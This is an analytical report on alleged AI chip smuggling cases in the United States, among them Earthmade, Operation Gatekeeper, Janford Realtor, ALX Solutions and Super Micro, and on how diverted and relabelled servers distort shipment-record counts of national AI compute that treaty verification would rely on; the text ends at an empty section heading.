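# Chip smuggling and the traceability of AI compute

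## What a count of a country's AI chips from shipment records requires

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. The best known are designed by the American company Nvidia and include the A100, H100, B200 and B300. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell install the chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and data centres run hundreds or thousands of these servers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. Intermediaries have still got many of them into China by naming a false end user (the organisation that will operate the chips) or by routing the goods through a country the restrictions did not cover.

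Prosecutors treat a smuggled shipment as an export offence, but it also makes a country's AI chips harder to count. A country's national stock is the AI chips physically present there on a given date. The obvious way to estimate it is a record-based count, which adds up the chips in shipment records and subtracts those that owners have since retired. Shipment records are any sales, export, customs or delivery documents that show who received which chips and where. Each smuggled server adds a wrong entry to the count.

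### Why an agreement would need national stocks

Frontier AI development takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments that agreed to limit it could enforce the limit through the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024) take this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would first locate a country's AI chips at one point in time and then keep them under watch. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres because covert sites may be hard to detect, developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They concede that the approach depends on preventing smuggling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want much the same knowledge for a strategy based on deterrence rather than a treaty limiting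 AI development. Their term "compute security" means knowing reliably where high-end AI chips are, using tools such as shipment monitoring and chip inventories.

The most detailed plan is a full treaty text drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation). Each member would move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity into a facility open to inspectors.

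An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, used to add up chips of different models. The draft sets it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also gives the figure as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers, with each multiply-and-add counted as two operations. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An A100, which Nvidia rates at 312 trillion operations per second, counts as about 0.32 H100e. A record that lists an "eight-chip server" without the model could therefore mean 8 H100e if the chips are H100s or about 2.5 if they are A100s.

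Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member would submit a register of its clusters giving the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. Even broken chips would stay on it until inspectors had certified their destruction. A count that reaches back before the treaty has to subtract retired chips without such certificates, because none exist for chips retired before then.

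To check the registers, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare recorded purchases with declared clusters. They argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They say satellites and aircraft can find sites of 10,000 H100e or more, but give them no role for clusters of 100 or fewer. They rate supply-chain records "very useful" to foreign verifiers at every cluster size down to 16. Yet they also put the number of H100s already smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million.

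Old chips matter even though new production will soon dwarf them because, according to the paper, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. By its calculations, which assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 1,000 H100e would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days, and 10,000 would do so in 1.2 days. A thousand H100s fit in 125 eight-chip servers. If a country held one million H100e, a count that was 99 per cent accurate could still miss 10,000 of them, enough to break the treaty's central rule in little more than a day. A count from shipment records that is accurate enough for economic statistics might therefore be useless for verifying compliance with the treaty.

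Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a chip count for a different reason. They describe a secure processor, built into the same device as an AI chip, that could prove to a foreign government what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Chips already in use have no such processor, so they expect a "census" of those chips, based on chip makers' records and any registries governments already keep. Some of the chips might then go back for retrofitting.

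They think a census could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of the relevant chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls require them to keep records. They acknowledge that governments could press companies to falsify records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centre. But they expect the unaccounted capacity to shrink to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

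That expectation is reasonable for chips that large cloud companies bought openly, but much less so for diverted chips. The duty to keep export records also applied to diverted shipments, and the people behind them used false papers to meet it.

### One chip and its papers

Suppose Nvidia sells an H100 to a server builder in the United States. The sale produces a purchase order and an invoice. The builder mounts the chip in a server with seven others, puts a serial number on the machine and sells it to a distributor abroad. The distributor sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. Real chains are often shorter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from a server builder. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics,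 and they usually sell through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

The export produces the fullest records. The builder, as exporter, holds a purchase order, a commercial invoice and the buyer's statement of who will use the goods and for what. It classifies the goods under an export control number and, if the destination requires one, obtains a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Before the server leaves the country, the builder or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the US government and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public can't.

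A carrier then issues an air waybill or a bill of lading, which describes the contents and the parties, and its logistics system records the package's movements. At the destination, a warehouse writes a receiving report. The distributor's sale to the reseller and the reseller's sale to the data centre produce new contracts and invoices. When the server arrives, the data centre should log it and enter its serial number in an inventory.

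The American exporter's knowledge usually ends at the first resale. It has its own invoice, its own filing and the buyer's statement, but the records of later sales belong to foreign companies. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, the exporter must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. US law also covers the foreign reseller because, as the government puts it, "the law follows the goods". But to trace a chip through a foreign company's books, investigators need access to them and perhaps an inspection abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald consider this impractical without formal cooperation from the other government.

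BIS holds the quantities and end users given in licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments, and its general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. Only data centres in its Validated End User programme must keep such logs, and they report twice a year. For everyone else, US files can show that 500 servers went to a company in Malaysia over two years, but not how many are there today.

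Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. Buyers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures, so the checks work mainly against violators of low to moderate sophistication. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, rate supply-chain records as "very useful". Part of the difference comes from access to records, since a treaty could give inspectors the files of foreign resellers, which BIS often cannot reach. But treaty inspectors would have to deal with states as well as smugglers, and more access does not help much if the resellers' files are also false.

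### What the export controls covered

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). They covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, which it could legally sell to China. On 17 October 2023 BIS released new rules that closed this route. BIS said they reinforced the 2022 controls on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. According to Aarne and Petrie, the 2023 update finally covered the relevant chips, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention.

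Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which had much less computing power than the H100. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export it to China, but in July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. The government later also allowed limited shipments of the more powerful H200 under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). These changes make a count more complicated but not less accurate, because the records show the true destination of an A800 or H20 that Nvidia sold lawfully to a Chinese customer.

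The licence requirements covered China and several other groups of countries that Washington regards as risky, but not Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the gap for Malaysia and Singapore lasted until November 2026, when a new rule added licence requirements for both countries.

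For most of the period, a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy H100s without a US licence, though not lawfully on behalf of a customer in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the controls also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. A seller who believed the buyer was a genuine local firm did not need to apply for a licence, so BIS had no occasion to review the named end user before the goods left. The records available for a later count therefore include no licence application for such a shipment.

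### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip, without the required licence, to a user or country other than the one named in its papers. Transshipment means sending goods through an intermediate country on the way to their real destination. It is an ordinary part of trade and does not distort a count as long as the papers give the final destination. A shell buyer is a company that buys goods on paper but is acting for an undisclosed customer. A smuggler can combine all three. For example, a shell buyer in Singapore might order servers, claim they are for its own data centre, take delivery in Malaysia and send them on to China.

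A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting capacity in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and running its programs there over the internet. Before November 2026, the controls dealt mainly with shipments and left this route open. The new rule requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of such access.

A count of a country's chips has to distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones. Rented chips are in Malaysia, where the records place them, so the count is right. An agreement concerned with who uses computing power would also need customer records, but that is a separate inquiry. The count is wrong when chips have been smuggled to China and the records still place them in Malaysia. Both arrangements can start with the same papers, a sale to a data centre operator in Southeast Asia, and telling them apart requires evidence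 about the site or the onward movement of the servers.

### The double error

Diversion makes the transit country's count too high, because it still includes chips that have left, and the destination's count too low by the same number. Suppose a Malaysian reseller receives 100 eight-chip H100 servers and secretly sends 60 of them to China. The records show 800 chips in Malaysia and none of this batch in China, but Malaysia actually has 320 and China has 480. Each country's count is off by 480, so the difference between the two is off by 960.

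The world total is still 800, so an auditor who compared the sum of all national counts with Nvidia's total sales would find no discrepancy.

If treaty registers are checked against sales records, China could leave the diverted chips out of its declaration and still pass. Malaysia could declare every chip on its soil and fall 480 short, which would look like concealment. Exposing the smuggler would not necessarily correct both counts. Proof that the servers left Malaysia justifies subtracting them from its count, but adding them to China's requires separate evidence that they arrived and are still in the country.

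## US exporters charged with falsifying destinations and labels

In four cases in Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa, US prosecutors accuse the owners of small companies and their associates of buying AI chips in the United States and exporting them with false papers, knowing that the real customers were in China.

Courts have tested these accounts to different degrees. Hao Global, a company in the Houston case, and its owner have pleaded guilty, though a guilty plea admits only the facts the defendant accepts. The accounts of the other three companies come from a criminal complaint, two indictments and what officials and reporters have said about them. Complaints and indictments are allegations. An investigator swears to a complaint, usually to justify an arrest, and an indictment is a formal charge by a grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's side.

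### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a server reseller in City of Industry, California. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department alleges that the servers in the case were worth more than $300 million (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

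According to the indictment, Earthmade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 from manufacturers in the United States and gave the manufacturers papers naming acceptable end users outside China. Freight forwarders took the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a US licence at the time, and the servers then went on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that the chips included A100s and H100s.

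STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) gives prosecutors' account of one order. In January 2024, Lui emailed an associate that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted to buy 70 servers. The email included an export-compliance form indicating that the company understood it could not sell or transship the servers to restricted destinations. Later that month, Lui ordered 27 of the servers, which contained H100s, from a US manufacturer for about $7.614 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur.

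Up to this point, a later auditor would find nothing wrong, because the purchase order, compliance form and packing list are consistent. The packing list may even have been accurate, since prosecutors say the servers did go through Malaysia. They allege that the claim that the servers would stay there was false, so tracking the shipment as far as Kuala Lumpur would only have confirmed the record.

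In another email soon after the shipment, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China, the Los Angeles Times reports. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that the recipient was a buyer based in China.

If each server held eight chips, the order added 216 H100s to Malaysia's count and none to China's. Based on the email, all 216 belong in China's count. By the arithmetic behind the draft treaty, even this modest number of chips could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 54 days.

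An auditor can treat the email as fairly good evidence that the servers left Malaysia for China in 2024, but it does not show whether they are still there. It is one unnamed person's statement, and no defence lawyer has yet had the chance to challenge it in court. But that person was involved in a sale that depended on the servers staying out of China, and so had little to gain by falsely telling an official that they had gone there.

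The public record has much less detail on the rest of the alleged shipments. The 27 servers account for about 2.5 per cent of the $300 million. At the price of that order, roughly $282,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers with about 8,500 chips in total. This conversion is crude because some of the servers held A100s, which had a different price and less capacity. If half of the 8,500 chips were A100s, the total would be about 5,600 H100e. The $300 million might also be what Earthmade charged for the servers, in which case there were fewer of them.

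Bank records support the scale of the allegation but don't show where the servers are. Kovar reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. An auditor comparing the payments with the export papers would have found payments from Malaysia for goods sent there. The only oddity is that the payers were shipping companies, which have little use for hundreds of AI servers of their own.

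Even if everything in the indictment is true, prosecutors have not made enough information public to fully correct the counts. China's total should rise by several thousand chips, but the $300 million covers shipments through both Malaysia and Singapore. Nobody has said how much went through each, so there is no way to tell how far to reduce either country's count. The manufacturer's files would help because they should list the models and serial numbers, but the Justice Department has not named the manufacturer. Kovar notes only that Earthmade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro machines and one from Dell.

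The end user is also unclear. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", while the Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* refers more generally to buyers in China. China's national stock of chips is the same either way, but an inspector would search for these chips quite differently if the buyer was a government computing centre rather than a commercial reseller.

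STL.News also reports that the indictment describes "staged dummy servers", a tactic that is more prominent in the Super Micro indictment. If prosecutors are right, a visitor to the address on Earthmade's papers might have seen machines there and concluded that the papers were accurate.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In the Earthmade case, the papers listed the wrong destination for the servers but seem to have described the servers correctly. The people behind the shipments in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-led investigation, also disguised what the goods were.

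Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that they had falsified to misdescribe the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Hao Global faced probation and a penalty of up to twice its gross gain.

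The Wire China reports that two other men have pleaded not guilty: Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the alleged offences from 1 November 2023, eleven months before the period covered by Hsu's plea begins.

According to that complaint, Gong's associates obtained the chips through "straw purchasers" and other intermediaries. They told sellers that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then went to several American warehouses, where people working for Gong allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that read SANDKYAN, the name of a company that does not exist. The export papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

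An undercover agent's observations, as well as documents, support this allegation. On 12 May 2025, the agent watched workers changing the labels in a New Jersey warehouse, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, a local news report. Federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and had them avoid saying that the goods were going to China. The Justice Department also accuses him of directing discussions about a cover story to get the authorities to release detained goods, and of joining conversations about giving the authorities false information on the final customer. If the allegations are true, auditors who use government files should be careful even with the explanations that companies gave after officials stopped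 a shipment.

Without the investigation, a later count would have placed at least some of these chips in the United States, because the last sale that mentioned them placed them there. The investigation has shown that this is wrong for an unknown number of H100s and H200s. Hsu's plea covers both completed and attempted exports, and the Justice Department's announcement does not separate them. The announcement also does not give the number of each model or the share that went to each destination, which it lists as China, Hong Kong and "other destinations". At the price per chip in the Earthmade order, $160 million would be about 4,500 H100s. Some of those never left the United States and some may have gone to other countries, so adding all 4,500 to China's count would be a mistake.

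Subtracting the seizures from the total does not solve the problem. The announcement's heading refers to more than $50 million of seized chips, but its text says the sum includes cash. Some of the seized goods also belong to the cases against Gong and Yuan, which Covering Katy describes as separate schemes from Hsu's. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), by contrast, connects the two men with the whole $160 million. Anyone compiling a list of smuggled chips from press reports could easily count the same chips twice.

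On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump signalled that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). Until lawful sales began, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence of diversion. Since then, an inspector has had to identify the individual chip to tell whether it was diverted, and relabelling can make that harder.

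### Why a false label does different damage from a false address

Suppose a shell buyer in the United States buys ten servers containing a total of 80 H100s and secretly sends them to China. It could describe the goods accurately but give a false address in Malaysia. The export filing would then show 80 H100s going to Malaysia, and Malaysia's count would be 80 too high.

Alternatively, the buyer could relabel the chips and declare them as computer parts for a company in Hong Kong, so the filing would show no AI chips. The last record of the H100s would be their sale to an American customer, so they would stay in the US count. China's count would be 80 too low in both cases, but the country whose count is 80 too high would differ.

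Each error also needs a different correction. An auditor who suspects false addresses can find them by pulling every filing that lists H100s for Malaysia and checking whether each buyer still has the chips. The model and quantity in a false filing are probably right, so only the country needs to be changed.

There is no such list for relabelled chips. The auditor would have to search through the far more numerous exports of ordinary computer parts without knowing what distinguishes the false ones. It would probably be easier to start with the original sales and ask each American buyer to produce its chips or show where they went. But a shell buyer might have kept no inventory or closed by then. The United States also has many more AI chips than Malaysia, so a few thousand missing chips would be a smaller share of its total and easier to overlook.

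Opening a box can expose a false label but not a false destination. A customs officer who finds H100s in a box of "computer parts" knows the label is false, but could see nothing wrong with correctly labeled H100s addressed to Kuala Lumpur, even if they were going elsewhere. A physical check would catch the false address only if someone visited the site in Malaysia and looked for the chips. In the Gatekeeper case, an agent inside a warehouse saw the labels being swapped, while the key evidence about Earthmade's 27 servers was an email about where they went after Malaysia.

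False labels can also make chips harder to trace after they arrive. If the workers in New Jersey removed the serial numbers along with the brand, treaty inspectors would struggle to match the chips in a data centre to the maker's sales, although an identifier stored in the chip might still allow a match. The Justice Department's announcement mentions the Nvidia labels but not the serial numbers, so it is unclear whether the workers removed those too.

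Hao Global's papers misidentified both the goods and the recipients. An auditor who discovered that a consignment declared as computer parts contained H100s would still not have known from the papers which company received them.

### Janford Realtor

In November 2025 federal agents arrested four people in a case in Tampa, Florida, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The indictment alleges that two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property transaction despite its name, and used it as a shell buyer for chips that went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. More than $3.89 million came from China to pay for the scheme.

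Prosecutors describe four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 separate H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

An auditor with only the sales records would have placed the 400 A100s with a property company in Florida. One who also had the export papers would probably have placed them in Malaysia or Thailand. If the indictment's allegation is true and the chips are still in use, they can be removed from those counts and 400 A100s, or about 126 H100e, added to China's. As with Earthmade, the Justice Department's summary does not give the number of chips that passed through each transit country.

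The two blocked exports should not be added to China's count. If the ten supercomputers had eight H100s each, they and the 50 H200s came to 130 chips, each with at least the capacity of an H100. On that assumption, law enforcement stopped slightly more computing capacity than the 400 older chips that got through provide. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, which would document the location of at least those chips.

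The Janford case also shows a limit of comparing buyers' and sellers' records. The chips came from an Alabama electronics company owned by another defendant, Brian Raymond. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say Earthmade's suppliers were deceived about the destination, but they accuse Raymond of taking part in the conspiracy, and the Justice Department says the scheme involved fake contracts. If the seller and the buyer agreed on a false story, their records would match and still be wrong. An outside auditor would do better to check whether the buyer, a property company, had a plausible use for 400 AI chips.

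### ALX Solutions

The case against ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, shows how an auditor might spot a false record but be unable to correct it. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* says that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded the company shortly after the October 2022 controls took effect. Investigators accuse them of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences between then and July 2025.

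The papers for at least 21 of the company's shipments named freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. Freight forwarders move other people's goods and would not normally run data centres, so a count based on the listed recipients would place the chips in Singapore or Malaysia without evidence that they were used there. Researchers might instead leave the chips out until someone identified an end user, but the chips would then be missing from every country's total.

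According to the complaint, none of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million in January 2024. Comparing who paid with who supposedly received the goods is a useful check because it requires only the exporter's own bank and shipping records. It would have been less useful for exposing Earthmade, whose reported $176 million came from Malaysia, where many of its servers first went.

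Investigators found stronger evidence on the defendants' phones, which held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. They also say ALX falsely labelled a December 2024 shipment containing chips that require a licence for export to China. The Justice Department's account does not give the number of chips in any shipment, and it identifies the model only by quoting the complaint's phrase "most powerful GPU chip on the market".

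A later auditor can therefore mark 21 shipments as doubtful but cannot reassign a definite number of chips from one country's total to another's. At the price in the Earthmade order, $10 million would buy about 280 H100s, so "tens of millions" could mean several hundred chips or a few thousand. The export filings would show the declared quantities, but those also need checking when a shipment's labels were false.

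### The ruling that excluded key evidence

A court has excluded important evidence in at least one of the US cases, but it is not publicly clear which one. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, from December 2026, counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions. It lists "one decision excluding key evidence" among the results, alongside guilty pleas and judgments, without identifying the case.

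Earthmade has one defendant, ALX two, Janford four and the Super Micro case three. Operation Gatekeeper brings the total to 14 if Hao Global counts as a defendant alongside Hsu, Gong and Yuan. The ruling therefore probably came in one of these five cases, but the EconoTimes account doesn't show which.

A separate dispute in the Gatekeeper case concerned what prosecutors had to hand over to the defence. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered them to provide unpublished White House communications about Trump's decision to relax restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China. Bloomberg Tax reports that defence lawyers thought the papers might help prove their client innocent, while prosecutors argued that H200 exports to China still needed a licence at the time of the alleged offences. The judge had indicated he might dismiss the case if the government refused. He then withdrew the order and delayed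 the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Neither order kept evidence out of the trial.

Whether evidence excluded by a judge can still help count chips depends on why it was excluded. Messages excluded because agents searched a phone unlawfully could still show accurately where the chips went. If the judge found a document unreliable, an auditor should distrust it too. An acquittal would mean that prosecutors had failed to prove a crime, and somebody would still have to find out whether the servers were in Malaysia.

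## The Super Micro case and the staged server inspections

The false records in the Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa cases were mostly documents, and an inspector who visited the address on them might have found no chips. In the Super Micro case, inspectors did visit the buyer's warehouses. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan accuse three people linked to the server builder of sending its servers to China through the buyer, which was in Southeast Asia, and putting replicas in the warehouses for inspectors to find.

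One of the three has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

### The indictment

The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

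According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get the sales past Super Micro's reviewers, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false documents presenting Company-1 as the end user.

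Earthmade allegedly deceived its suppliers from outside. In the Super Micro case, according to the indictment, a director of the supplier helped arrange the orders, and some of the people who should have questioned the buyer's story had helped write it.

Outsiders without such help have had less success. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which US authorities accuse three men of using fake end-user certificates and sham buyers in Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained controlled chips. Another company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Neither order distorted any country's count, because no servers moved.

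### Who Company-1 was

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, citing unnamed sources. The sources also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and says its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, and US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Reuters repeated the story in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

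Besides its unnamed sources, Bloomberg used data on OBON's imports under the trade code that covers AI servers. Imports fell steeply around October 2024, when, according to the indictment, Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and slowed again before Super Micro's next review that summer. The autumn drop is a more telling match than the spring rise, because any Thai importer might have rushed its orders in spring 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was about to require licences for Thailand.

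The later Tom's Hardware article *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says "further investigation revealed" the Thai buyer and the deliveries to Alibaba, but it names no new source for either. The article is therefore not enough to count as a second confirmation.

OBON is therefore the likely buyer, but nobody has established this publicly. Super Micro's customer list would probably show whether it was. Fortune (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 biggest buyers, and Bloomberg adds that it once ranked eleventh by profit. Super Micro would not discuss its relationship with OBON with Bloomberg. Until someone confirms the name, an auditor knows that the chip count for a country in Southeast Asia is too high, and has good but unconfirmed grounds for thinking the country is Thailand.

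### Why the indictment has two sums

Company-1 paid Super Micro about $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. That total includes servers regardless of where they were built or ended up. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

News reports often merge the two. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, for instance, describes a conspiracy to divert "at least $2.5 billion worth" of servers. The Justice Department's summary refers to "massive quantities" reaching China, but gives a dollar figure only for the spring of 2025.

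The other $2 billion of servers may also have left Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the scheme ran throughout the period, and they may have singled out those weeks because they had the best evidence for them. The weeks also fall just before the expected licence requirement for Thailand, so an unusually large share of the servers may have moved then.

If Company-1 is OBON, some of the servers it bought may be in Thailand, where the records place them, rather than in China. A person familiar with Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped to create, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several firms supplying Siam AI with servers in Thailand. Siam AI says it had no part in any smuggling and imports chips for its own use.

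The difference between the two sums affects the compute count more than the uncertainty about which chips the servers held. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as restricted chips. An H200 has the same computing capacity as an H100, while a B200, at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counts as roughly 2.3 H100e. The table converts both sums to H100e, assuming eight chips per server. It uses the Earthmade price of $282,000 for an H100 server and, purely for illustration, $500,000 for a B200 server.

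| Sum | If all were H100 servers | If all were B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | about 1,800 servers, 14,500 H100e | about 1,000 servers, 18,600 H100e |
| $2.5 billion | about 8,900 servers, 71,000 H100e | 5,000 servers, 91,000 H100e |

Assuming B200s instead of H100s raises the estimate by less than a third, while using the larger sum instead of the smaller one raises it almost fivefold. An auditor who believed the indictment could add roughly 14,500 H100e to China's count with some confidence, but adding 71,000 would mean assuming that Company-1 kept none of the servers.

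### The inspections

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 well before the alleged burst of diversion. Bloomberg, following the indictment, reports that sales to Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024. The rapid growth in sales prompted an audit and a temporary halt to shipments that October. The compliance team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The alleged diversion of $510 million began late that month.

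Prosecutors blame two of the defendants, Liaw and Chang, for the failure of these checks. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary based on the indictment, the two worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. The leases suggest that someone had asked where Company-1 would run thousands of AI servers, a question it would have had trouble answering without them.

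In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team went to inspect the servers. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas of Super Micro servers, and that the real ones had already gone to China. They say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all, and they have published photographs of some in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Bloomberg reports that Company-1 allegedly paid for one auditor's off-site entertainment during the visit.

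At eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold 16,856 chips. At the Earthmade price, the servers would have cost about $594 million, roughly a quarter of what Company-1 spent. Some of its other purchases may have been at other sites, or may have been cheaper or more expensive models. Still, an auditor with the complete sales ledger could have asked where the remaining servers were, even if they believed all 2,107 were real.

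The replicas may have satisfied the company's auditors, but a few days after the August visit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

The Commerce Department then arranged its own visit, a post-shipment verification, in which US officials check that the declared buyer has the exported goods. EconoTimes reports that a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, shows Sun and others using a hair dryer. The Justice Department says surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker as they unpacked some of the replicas from the August audit, used the hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and replicas, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro boxes.

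Sun also allegedly attended the inspection. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say he answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. The Indian Express reports an allegation that he made false statements to a Commerce Department officer about servers that were already in China.

The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say that it worked, so it is unclear what the officers recorded. A report certifying that the servers were present would badly mislead a later auditor, while one that recorded suspicions would be the first indication in the file of a link to China.

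### What a serial-number check proves

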